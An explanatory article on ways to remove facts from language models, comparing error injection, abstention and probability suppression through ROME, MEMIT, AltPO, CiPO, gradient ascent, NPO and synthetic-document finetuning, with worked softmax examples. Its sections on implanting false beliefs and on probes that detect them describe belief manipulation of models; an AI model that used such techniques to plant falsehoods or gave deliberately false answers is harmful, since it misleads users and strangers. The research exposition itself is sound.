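# Objectives for removing facts from language models: error injection, probability suppression and abstention

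## What it means to remove a fact from a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. In learning to do this from a very large body of writing, it also picks up facts, such as who runs a company or which city is a country's capital. Removing a fact means changing the trained model so that it no longer supplies it but otherwise works as before. Researchers study this as model editing and as machine unlearning.

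People want to remove facts from language models for several reasons. A model may have memorised a private person's address. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, although Bogen, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that people still debate how it applies to a trained model. Authors and publishers object to models that reproduce their work. Some knowledge is also dangerous, such as how to make a biological weapon.

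### From a prompt to an answer

The running example is the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). The true answer is Spain, and an edit may try to replace it with the false answer Sweden. The fact behind the prompt has a subject (the university), a relation (is located in) and an object (Spain), usually written (s, r, o).

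The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model used in many experiments on removing facts, has 28. Each layer adds to the hidden state at each position. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms the state at each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

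Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary held only four tokens, and that after the Madrid prompt their logits were 4 for "Spain", 3 for "Madrid", 2 for "the" and 0 for "Sweden". The exponentials are about 54.6, 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 83.1, so "Spain" gets a probability of about 0.66 and "Sweden" about 0.01. Because the probabilities must sum to one, "Spain" can lose nearly all of its share without any change in its own logit if another logit rises enough.

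### Why there is no record to erase

In a language model, a large set of weights together produces a high logit for "Spain" on this prompt. The university's location isn't stored in a single cell, as it would be in a database, so the fact can't be removed by deleting one cell.

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) analyzes how the model Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads read the subject and raise the logits of words associated with the Colosseum, including Rome and Italy. Others read the relation and raise the logits of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. Italy gets the highest logit because both groups raise it. Most of these contributions would not produce the right answer alone, so the fact cannot be equated with any single one of them.

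Language models can also retrieve the same fact through more than one set of layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested 2,000 factual prompts on each of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They passed the subject's hidden state through only a few chosen layers and filled the skipped layers with activations from a different subject (for example, Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel). They looked for sets of layers from which none could be dropped without losing the right answer. These sets averaged about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding. When they allowed the search to include deeper layers, they found a second, different route to the same answer for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The search was greedy, so it probably missed others. Hochman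 and colleagues do not know whether the models use these second routes in ordinary operation or whether the routes are left over from training.

### The objective and the editing method

Removing a fact requires choosing an objective and an editing method. The objective is the quantity that the edit or training run increases or decreases, such as the probability of "Spain". The editing method is the procedure that changes the weights to achieve this. The two are easy to confuse because papers often introduce them together. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) treats them as separate choices, so each objective can be used with any of several methods.

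*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats a weight matrix in one layer's MLP as a memory that returns a stored value for each key. ROME computes a key for the subject by averaging activations at the subject's last token over several texts. It then searches for a value that makes the model predict the new object, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "[subject] is a". Finally, it adds a rank-one matrix to the weights so that the key returns the new value and other stored pairs change as little as possible. ROME edits one fact at a time and in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

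MEMIT, introduced by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), extends the idea to thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). ROME requires the new pair to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises a squared error, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model edited with MEMIT gave the requested answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied one edit after another. ROME is still in use, for example in *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements.

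Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact in a language model barely helps predict where an edit will work, although the name of the ROME paper suggests that one first locates a fact and then edits it there. They tested 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, which scrambles the subject with noise and then restores the original hidden states a few layers at a time to see which of them bring back the right answer. The choice of layer to edit alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. An edit at layer 6 could succeed on a fact that tracing placed ten layers later. They suggest this is because an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others. If so, a successful edit may leave unchanged whatever originally produced "Spain".

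Machine unlearning usually starts from a larger request than one triple. The developer has a forget set, the examples whose content should go, and a retain set, the examples whose content should stay. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, give the usual form of the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

The forget term expresses the removal objective. The retain term is commonly either the ordinary next-token loss on the retain set or a penalty on any departure from the original model's probabilities there (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The weight λ sets the trade-off between forgetting and preserving the model's other knowledge. ROME uses a similar loss to find a value, with one term for the requested change and a divergence penalty to preserve the subject's other properties.

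Editing and unlearning differ mostly in what they specify. Qiu, Tan and colleagues write in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) that editing sets the target knowledge in advance, while unlearning aims to remove knowledge without necessarily replacing it. The ideal result of unlearning is often a model retrained without the forget set. An unlearning request may also name a whole entity, such as a person or a book, and someone then has to write or generate texts to represent everything the model knows about it.

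### The editing problems

Hase and colleagues applied ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning to five problems to test whether another kind of edit would fit the tracing results better. In the formulas, θ denotes the weights, and only the input and the objective change from row to row.

| Problem | Input | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | The Madrid prompt | maximise p_θ(Sweden \| input) |
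| Tracing reversal | The Madrid prompt | maximise p_θ(o_noise \| input), where o_noise is the model's output when noise scrambles the subject |
| Fact erasure | The Madrid prompt | minimise p_θ(Spain \| input) |
| Fact amplification | The Madrid prompt | maximise p_θ(Spain \| input) |
| Fact forcing | The prompt with a scrambled subject | maximise p_θ(Spain \| input) |

Only error injection and fact erasure suit someone who wants to remove a fact, because amplification and forcing strengthen the true answer and tracing reversal was designed for the localisation question. In general form, error injection is arg max_θ p_θ(o_false | s, r) and fact erasure is arg min_θ p_θ(o_true | s, r). Error injection specifies what the model should say afterwards, whereas erasure only lowers the probability of the true answer, which shifts to the next most likely tokens. Erasure also requires the true answer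 to have some probability to begin with, so Hase and colleagues kept only facts whose true answer had a probability of at least 0.02, which cut their sample from 652 to 489.

The third objective, abstention, is missing from the table. Patil and colleagues call it the "empty response" and write it as arg max p(d | x), where x is the prompt and d is a fixed string. They tried "I don't know" and the meaningless word "dummy" as the string. Mathematically, this is error injection with a different target, but to a reader, "I don't know" makes no claim about the university, unlike the false answer "Sweden".

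### What the scores measure

Hase and colleagues grade an edit with three scores, which they adapted from the ROME paper and rescaled so that 1 is the best result. Write p for a probability before the edit and p′ for the same probability after it. For error injection, the rewrite score is the gain in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible gain:

rewrite score = (p′(Sweden) − p(Sweden)) / (1 − p(Sweden))

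For erasure, where the aim is to bring a probability down to zero, Patil and colleagues give the form 1 − p′(Spain) / p(Spain). The paraphrase score is the same calculation on reworded prompts, such as "is situated in" for "is located in", averaged over the rewordings. The neighbourhood score uses a similar subject with the same true answer, for example another Spanish university, and checks that the edit has not spilled over:

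neighbourhood score = 1 − |p′(Sweden) − p(Sweden)| / (0.5 + |p(Sweden) − 0.5|)

The denominator is the largest possible change, so a score of 1 means no change. As written, the formula measures only the probability of the false answer. An erasure that also made the model less likely to answer "Spain" for the University of Barcelona could leave the score almost unchanged if the lost probability went to answers other than "Sweden".

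ROME's average rewrite score at layer 6 of GPT-J is 99%, which is near-complete success at what the edit requested. The figure is partly a result of how Hase and colleagues tuned their methods, which they kept from scoring above 99% because higher scores were easy to reach. The four-token example shows how little we can conclude from such a score. One edit below raises the logit of "Sweden" from 0 to 9, and the other lowers that of "Spain" from 4 to −2.

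| Next token | Before | After raising "Sweden" | After lowering "Spain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 0.657 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Madrid | 0.242 | 0.002 | 0.702 |
| the | 0.089 | 0.001 | 0.258 |
| Sweden | 0.012 | 0.990 | 0.035 |
| Rewrite score | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first edit leaves the logit of "Spain" at 4. "Spain" is now the second most likely answer, still ahead of "Madrid" by the same ratio, and anyone who ruled out "Sweden" would find "Spain" at the top of the list. The second edit makes "Madrid" the most likely answer, which is enough to work out the country. Real edits are messier because they change weights in the middle of the network and so change many logits at once. But the rewrite score still measures only one probability on one prompt. The other two scores add more prompts but also measure only outputs, which is why Patil and colleagues could recover facts from models whose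 rewrite scores were above 90%.

### Removing knowledge and hiding it

A model that does not output "Spain" may have lost the fact, or may still contain it without outputting it. Bogen and colleagues call the corresponding aims removal and output suppression. "Hiding" is a less ambiguous name for the second, because "suppression" also commonly means lowering the true answer's probability, an objective that may or may not remove the fact.

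Achieving one aim does not guarantee the other. A filter that blocks certain outputs hides information without changing the model. A filter for pictures of Spiderman must be able to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole keeps the knowledge it withholds. Conversely, a model trained from scratch without any document containing a certain phone number might still produce the number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

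Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by whether their designers intend to remove knowledge or suppress it. They class gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the forget set less probable, as removal. They class training on "I don't know" and training on incorrect answers as suppression. But their survey also reports findings that many methods meant to remove knowledge may only hide it in practice.

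Whether hiding a fact is enough depends on why someone wanted it removed, and the sources disagree about harmful knowledge. Ren and colleagues think that data-protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while hiding may be enough for harmful knowledge. Patil and colleagues still see a problem if a model could describe how to build a bioweapon but declines to. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on what access people have to the model. A company that serves a model only through its own interface can monitor the questions and filter the replies. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can inspect the hidden states or train the model further, and can run it without the company's filter.

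## Training the model to give a false answer

Error injection raises the probability of a chosen false answer, such as "Sweden" for a prompt about which country Madrid is in. ROME and MEMIT do this for individual facts, while counterfactual tuning trains the model on many texts that contain false answers.

### What one training step does

To maximise the probability of "Sweden", training minimises the loss L = −log p(Sweden). This loss is zero when "Sweden" has a probability of 1 and grows as the probability falls. Its derivatives with respect to the logits are:

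∂L/∂z_Sweden = p(Sweden) − 1

∂L/∂zᵢ = p(i), for every other token i

Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative. With a step size of η, the logit of "Sweden" rises by η(1 − p(Sweden)), and the logit of every other token falls by η times that token's probability. The logit of "Spain" falls furthest at first because "Spain" starts as the most likely answer. The table applies steps of size 1 to the four-token example, whose logits start at 4, 3, 2 and 0.

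| Next token | Before | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 0.657 | 0.529 | 0.404 | 0.171 |
| Madrid | 0.242 | 0.295 | 0.284 | 0.144 |
| the | 0.089 | 0.126 | 0.144 | 0.092 |
| Sweden | 0.012 | 0.050 | 0.168 | 0.593 |

"Madrid" becomes more likely in the first step even though its logit falls, because "Spain" loses more probability than "Sweden" gains. By the fourth step "Sweden" is well ahead, but "Spain" is still second and would remain so with more steps. The gap between the logits of "Spain" and "Madrid" shrinks in proportion to the difference between their probabilities, so it shrinks more slowly as the two get closer. With small steps it never reaches zero. As training continues, "Sweden" takes nearly all the probability, and the downward push on the other tokens fades.

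In a real model, the order of the remaining answers can change, but error injection doesn't push it in any particular direction. If "Sweden" reaches a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01 whether "Spain" has a probability of 0.009 or 0.000001.

### Replacement text for a whole book

A single false object is not enough to remove a book from a model, because a book connects thousands of names and events. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, made an early attempt to remove whole books, using Meta's Llama 2 7B. They wanted the model to continue any passage from the Harry Potter books as if it had never been trained on them, and called such a continuation the generic prediction. They argued that lowering the probability of the real next word would not produce the generic prediction, because a model that became less likely to output "Ron" after "Harry Potter's two best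 friends are" would just output "Hermione".

They built the generic predictions as follows:

1. They trained a copy of the model further on the books. Tokens whose logits are higher in this copy are probably specific to Harry Potter.
2. They had GPT-4 list distinctive terms from the books and suggest a generic replacement for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Tom" for Ron. The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries.
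3. They substituted these replacements into the text and ran the original model on the result, which gave a vector of logits v at each position.
4. They compared v with the logits of the further-trained copy on the original text and penalised every token that the copy favoured: v_generic = v − 5 · max(0, v_copy − v).
5. They took the token with the highest remaining logit as the label for that position, and fine-tuned the original model on the original text with these labels.

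Where the label differs from the real next word, the last step is ordinary error injection, with the update described above. The label often matches the real next word, because predicting most words in a novel doesn't depend on knowing the plot.

After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 0.22 to zero (to four decimal places), and the probability of "the" had risen from 0.09 to 0.57. The model's score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Its general ability, measured by accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion, dropped slightly from 0.577 to 0.557.

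Eldan and Russinovich's model gave false answers, although they had not set out to produce them. When asked who Harry Potter is, it answered that he is a British actor, writer and director. Some real knowledge also remained. The model still gave "Mudblood" as the wizarding insult for people with non-magical parents, and *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian easily brought out Harry Potter facts after unlearning. Eldan and Russinovich expected non-fiction to be harder to unlearn because it has fewer distinctive names to replace.

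### Preferring a false answer to the true one

Later methods use a single loss to make the false answer more probable and the true one less probable. In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) tested their version, AltPO, on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers first teach a model about all the authors, then try to remove its knowledge of 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because no model knew these authors beforehand, researchers can easily train a comparison model that has never seen the removed ones.

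AltPO begins by giving the model each question with its true answer and an instruction to write another version with different but plausible facts. One of the invented authors, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, has a father who is a civil engineer. The alternatives made him a florist, a chef, a dentist and an audiologist. Mekala and colleagues sampled five alternatives per question and trained on each of them with this loss:

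L = −(2/β) · log σ(β · m)

m = log[p′(false answer) / p(false answer)] − log[p′(true answer) / p(true answer)]

Here p is the probability under the original model and p′ is the probability under the model being trained. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a small constant. The margin m grows when the false answer becomes more probable relative to the true one. The full loss also includes a retain term.

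This loss lowers the probability of "Spain" much more than plain error injection does. For single-token answers the softmax denominators cancel, so m is the change in the gap between the logits of "Sweden" and "Spain". Each step raises the "Sweden" logit and lowers the "Spain" logit by the same amount, leaving the logits of "Madrid" and "the" unchanged. With β = 0.1 and steps of size 1, "Sweden" reaches a probability of 0.52 after four steps, similar to its probability under error injection. But "Spain" drops to 0.03, the lowest of the four, whereas under error injection it was second at 0.17.

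Mekala and colleagues compared AltPO with other objectives on Llama 2 7B. The table shows their results for removing 10% of the authors. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the model with the retrained one, based on the probability each assigns to the true answer relative to several wrong ones. A value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between them. The text-quality test also gives a p-value, but compares how much of the two models' output looks like gibberish. Forget utility is the share of answers about the removed authors that GPT-4o mini judged coherent and consistent with the question.

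| Model | Forget quality | Text-quality test | Forget utility | General utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Retrained without the authors | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Suppression only (NPO) | 0.68 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Preference for "I don't know" | 0.37 | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁶ | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

NPO nearly matches AltPO on forget quality, so the main advantage of the false answers is that the model still produces sensible sentences. When asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, the AltPO model produced the answer that her father was a well-known actor and her mother a military officer. The NPO model answered a similar question with a string of broken words.

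When Mekala and colleagues trained only on the false answers, a setup they consider close to Eldan and Russinovich's, forget quality was 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is still a clear failure. The logit example suggests that this happened because the test compares the true answer with wrong answers that the model never trained on, and error injection can leave the true answer more probable than those.

The number of alternatives also matters. With one alternative, forget quality was only 0.06, and the model gave its own answers about the removed authors an average probability of 0.87. With five, forget quality rose to 0.74 and the average probability fell to 0.78. With ten, the probability fell further, to 0.65, but forget quality also fell, to 0.25.

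The good text quality did not fully carry over to a second model, Llama 3.2 3B. AltPO's forget quality there was 0.51, but the text-quality test gave 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, so its answers were distinguishable from those of a retrained model. TOFU is also a fairly easy setting, since the model learns each fact through brief fine-tuning just before researchers try to remove it. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 famous people whom models already knew from pretraining. Mekala and colleagues say that a similar preference method also led models to make things up about other people on RWKU, which they attribute to the lack of a retain term.

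### Replacing the reasoning as well

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a removed fact can appear there even when the final answer omits it. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) tested a method that trained the model to answer "I don't know" but did not target its reasoning. The model answered only 5% of the questions about removed facts correctly, but its reasoning scored 0.64 for leakage on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's own method, also called CiPO, replaces both the reasoning and the answer.

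First, the model writes a plausible false answer to each question. It then receives that answer as though it were true and writes reasoning that leads to it. In one example, the true answer is Wei-Jun Chen, a fictional author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992. In the replacement reasoning, the model recalls a "Shun-Lin Kao" instead, double-checks his birth date, confirms it and adds two book titles. This imitates the way the model normally checks a fact.

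Li and colleagues then train the model on these false traces and answers as a warm-up. In each later round they collect the model's current responses to the same questions and train it to prefer the false version, using a loss called SimPO:

L = −log σ( (β/|y_f|) · log p(y_f) − (β/|y_c|) · log p(y_c) − γ )

y_f is the false trace and answer, y_c is the model's current response, and |y| is the length of a response in tokens. The constant γ sets the margin by which the false response should score above the current one. Unlike AltPO's loss, this one doesn't compare the model with the original, which still contains the fact. Collecting new responses in every round focuses the training on whatever the model still reveals.

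The main experiments used a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B trained on TOFU questions with added reasoning. Forgetting was scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means that nothing of the original remains. After 10% of TOFU's authors were removed, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.55 for answers and from 0.05 to 0.45 for reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 62% to 59%. R²MU, a rival method that scrambles the model's internal states during its reasoning, caused about as much forgetting (0.51 and 0.57) but damaged the model's other knowledge more.

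Li and colleagues also tested CiPO on 260 questions about real public figures, half of them for removal. Accuracy on that half fell from 80% to 32%, and leakage in the reasoning fell from 0.79 to 0.44. Accuracy on the other half was almost unchanged, at 81% compared with 79%. A second model, based on Qwen3 8B, gave similar results. The model still answered about a third of the removal questions correctly, so it had not lost all of the knowledge, although the abstract describes CiPO as "completely removing" it from the reasoning and the answer. Some of those correct answers could be guesses, but it's hard to know how many because the paper gives no score for a retrained model on these questions.

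As with AltPO, the false texts had little effect by themselves. The model had forgotten almost nothing after the warm-up, and most of the forgetting came from the preference rounds, which also make the model's existing answers less likely.

### False documents

A third approach trains the model on realistic documents from an imagined world in which the false statement is true. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe a version developed at Anthropic. They write a detailed account of the imagined world and extract its key facts. Another language model then lists kinds of document that might mention each fact, such as news articles or textbook passages, and writes and revises many of them. The target model, usually Claude 3.5 Haiku, trains on about 40,000 of these documents as if they were ordinary pretraining text. Researchers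 say that a model "believes" a statement if it behaves as though the statement were true across many contexts.

Wang and colleagues suggest using the method to overwrite hazardous knowledge. They report that models trained on incorrect information about dangerous topics almost always repeated it, even under jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), and that their other abilities were unaffected. This is good evidence about the models' outputs, but it doesn't establish that the original knowledge is gone.

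Another of their examples suggests that training a model to give a false answer may not remove the true one. They trained Haiku on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model then used the false law to solve a physics problem. But when they showed it descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the real one.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deep such beliefs go by trying to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B using a persuasive system prompt, a weight-editing method called AlphaEdit, and synthetic documents. The system prompt changed the model's answers, but the effect often disappeared when someone challenged them. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one consequence of a false fact without the rest, which suggests that edits in the style of ROME may not produce a coherent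 set of false beliefs.

Synthetic documents worked much better. Models trained on them used the false facts in code, in cause-and-effect questions and in rough numerical estimates. They mostly kept to these facts when told "You were just finetuned on something false" and when another model pointed out contradictions in a debate. Facts that contradict basic science were the main exception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the related point that whether a belief holds up across contexts probably depends mostly on its content, whatever its source.

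Slocum and colleagues also examined the models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Ordinary truth probes usually classified the implanted statement as true and the original fact as false. They then trained stricter probes on Llama 3.1 8B to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the implanted facts but missed the most plausible ones, including three of the five about events before the model's training cutoff. Separating the two doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the falsehood, because the probe may be detecting some quirk of the synthetic documents.

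None of these tests measures how much of the original fact survives, and Slocum and colleagues say that they did not study resistance to extraction. One of their transcripts suggests that the original fact can still appear in the model's reasoning. After they trained Qwen3 32B on the false claim that cakes bake best at 450°F, the model mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F is common advice, then chose 450°F. That would satisfy someone who only wanted to change the model's recipes, but the training had clearly not removed the 350°F figure.

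Training a model on a false fact can also change unrelated beliefs or fail to change related ones. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes a 3-billion-parameter model that adjusted related beliefs as expected but also changed unrelated ones. An 8-billion-parameter model changed unrelated beliefs less but did not always adjust related ones to fit the false fact.

The method also requires a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training one model to accept any statement placed in a special part of its prompt. After training on 10,000 such statements, Qwen3 8B acted on new ones in 86% of simple tests without mentioning the prompt, versus 9% for the original model. Models trained separately on documents about a single fact still held to it better under pressure,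 but they lost some of their ability to tell real entities from invented ones. A more basic weakness of the prompt-based version for removal is that the false statement has to be in the prompt, so anyone who can run the model without that prompt can still ask for the original fact.

### A false address

The argument for error injection is that the developer can choose the answer users see, or at least the kind of answer, and the model gives it fluently. Mekala and colleagues argue that gibberish can reveal what a developer removed, and Li and colleagues argue the same about consistent refusals. A believable false answer doesn't show users that anything was removed.

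A home address is a hard case for this argument. Suppose a woman asks a company to remove her address from its model, and the company trains the model to give a different one. AltPO and CiPO both use prompts that request plausible alternatives, and a plausible address is quite likely to be real. If a stalker asks the model where the woman lives, the false answer protects her but may send him to the home of a stranger who never agreed to this. The methods' strengths make the problem worse, because a fluent and confident answer gives him no reason to doubt it. Training on false documents might produce the most convincing answers, since models easily learn plausible details such as an ordinary address.

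The company could choose an address that doesn't exist. This protects the stranger, but anyone who looks it up will find it's false and may suspect the model was edited. Training on several false addresses, as AltPO does, makes the model less sure of each one but may involve more strangers. Mekala and colleagues suggest filtering out low-confidence answers. That would help, but the user would then get no address, which is close to abstention.

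One fair defense of error injection is that a retrained model might invent an address too. In the TOFU experiments, the average probability the retrained model assigned to its own answers about authors absent from its training data was 0.89, higher than the 0.78 for AltPO. But a retrained model invents an answer as a side effect of not having learned the fact, whereas here the company deliberately trains the model to give a false one. Patil and colleagues, who test error injection among other objectives, remark that in practice people do not want wrong answers to sensitive questions.

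The objection is weaker for hazardous knowledge. A false step in instructions for making a pathogen mostly misleads people who want to make one, and the edit is meant to make them fail. But a student or laboratory safety officer who asks about the same subject may get the same false answer.

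## Lowering the probability of the true answer

Probability suppression lets a company remove a woman's address from a model without inventing another address for her. The training only makes the true answer less likely, so the company does not control which other answers become more likely.

### Fact erasure and gradient ascent

Let p be the probability of the true answer, such as "Spain". Fact erasure minimises p, and gradient ascent minimises log p. Gradient ascent gets its name because it raises the loss −log p, which ordinary training lowers. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model learned the forget set by descending this loss, so ascending it should roughly undo the learning.

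A lower p always means a lower log p, so the two objectives agree on which of two models has better forgotten a one-word answer. They differ in how hard they push as p changes. The derivatives with respect to the logit of "Spain" are:

∂p/∂z_Spain = p(1 − p)

∂(log p)/∂z_Spain = 1 − p

Each training step lowers the logit by the step size times this derivative. The table gives the derivative at four values of p.

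| p(Spain) | Fact erasure | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.07 | 0.065 | 0.93 |
| 0.007 | 0.0070 | 0.99 |
| 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 1.00 |

The two columns differ by a factor of 1/p, because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. This factor is 1.4 in the top row and about 1,400 in the bottom row.

The gradient of fact erasure vanishes as p, the probability of the true answer, approaches zero. If training could adjust the logits directly, each halving of a small p would take about twice as many steps as the one before. The objective is therefore fairly safe, since training changes the model little once the answer is unlikely. It is also weak, because the true answer can keep a small probability for a long time, and the probability of an answer that starts out unlikely will hardly change.

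Gradient ascent has the opposite problem, because log p has no minimum and training never reaches an endpoint. Even when "Spain" is already very unlikely, each step lowers its logit by almost the full step size, and each halving of p takes about as many steps as the last. In a real model, continuing to lower that logit requires further changes to weights that also serve other purposes.

Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. They show with a simple classifier that the gradient for an already forgotten example keeps a constant size, so the model can move away from its starting point at a steady rate throughout training. They then used gradient ascent alone to remove 5% of the invented authors in TOFU from a language model. Its general ability soon dropped to zero, and its outputs turned into gibberish. Forget quality, which measures similarity to a retrained model, improved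 briefly and then fell, probably because training carried the model towards the retrained one and then well past it.

### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose that after the Madrid prompt the model gives "Spain" a probability of 0.70, "Portugal" 0.15 and "Mexico" 0.05. All other tokens, treated here as one, have the remaining 0.10. If p is the probability of "Spain", a gradient-ascent step of size η lowers the logit of "Spain" by η(1 − p) and raises every other logit by η times that token's probability. The error-injection update has the same form with the signs reversed.

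With η = 1, the logit of "Spain" falls by 0.30, while those of "Portugal", "Mexico" and the rest rise by 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10. Multiplying each old probability by the exponential of its logit's change gives 0.519, 0.174, 0.053 and 0.111, which add up to 0.856. Dividing by that total gives the new probabilities, shown in the second column of numbers below. Repeating the procedure gives the other columns.

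| Next token | Before | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps | After 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 0.700 | 0.606 | 0.294 | 0.039 | 0.0003 |
| Portugal | 0.150 | 0.204 | 0.407 | 0.681 | 0.945 |
| Mexico | 0.050 | 0.061 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.010 |
| Everything else | 0.100 | 0.129 | 0.213 | 0.215 | 0.045 |

"Portugal" gains the most probability. In the first step it gains 57% of what "Spain" loses, although it held only half of the probability outside "Spain". Between the fifth and eighth steps it gains another 0.264, of which only 0.039 comes from "Spain" and the rest from "Mexico" and everything else.

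Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They prove that when a gradient-ascent step lowers the probability of one answer in a simple softmax classifier, the probability of the most likely other answer must rise. The step multiplies each probability by a factor and then divides by the average factor, weighted by the old probabilities, so an answer's probability rises if its factor is above the average. The most likely remaining answer gets the largest upward push on its logit, so it has the largest factor and its probability rises. In the example, "Spain" has the smallest factor, so its probability falls. The probabilities of the answers in between can rise or fall.

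What happens to them depends on the starting distribution. Ren and Sutherland tried single steps on a classifier with 50 classes:

- When all classes had a probability of about 0.02, the lost probability spread evenly.
- When a few classes dominated and the step pushed down the likeliest one, the other dominant classes gained and the rest barely changed.
- When the step pushed down a class that already had a probability of only about 0.00001, the likeliest class rose sharply and every other class fell, including others that had been fairly likely.

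A fact to be removed usually starts as the model's most likely answer, as in the second case. If training continues after the model has stopped giving that answer, the fact ends up in the third case. This is a good reason to stop training early, in addition to limiting damage to other knowledge.

The effect also appears in language models. Ren and Sutherland trained several models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. As training went on, all the responses they tracked became less likely, even the preferred ones. The lost probability went to the token the model already ranked highest at each position. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the training data). In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame the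 same effect for the narrow range of solutions that mathematics models try after reinforcement learning.

The proof covers one step and assumes that only the output layer changes. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) warns that such a result may not describe a whole training run, because the model keeps changing and other parts of the loss interfere. A retain term is one such part. The squeezing effect therefore predicts the first substitute for the true answer better than it predicts the model's final behaviour.

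That first substitute can reveal the true answer, as "Madrid" did in the earlier four-token example. Developers can add other wordings of the fact to the forget set, but the next most likely answer then gains probability instead.

### Slowing gradient ascent down

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as the true answer becomes less likely. Zhang and colleagues derived it from DPO by keeping the rejected response and dropping the preferred one. As before, p is the original model's probability for the true answer, and p′ is the probability under the model being trained:

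L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + (p′/p)^β)

This is also the loss of AltPO without the false answer. The 1 inside the logarithm does the important work. Without it, the loss would be twice log p′ plus a constant, which is just gradient ascent. With it, the loss can't fall below zero. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

∇L_NPO = w · ∇log p′

w = 2p′^β / (p′^β + p^β)

At the start p′ equals p, so w is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. As p′ falls, w shrinks towards zero at a rate set by the constant β. With β = 0.1, a common choice, a single token whose probability drops from 0.7 to 0.0007 still has a weight of 0.67. But p′ is usually the probability of a whole sentence, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If training halves the probability of every token in a 30-token answer, p′ falls to about a billionth of p, and the weight drops to 0.22.

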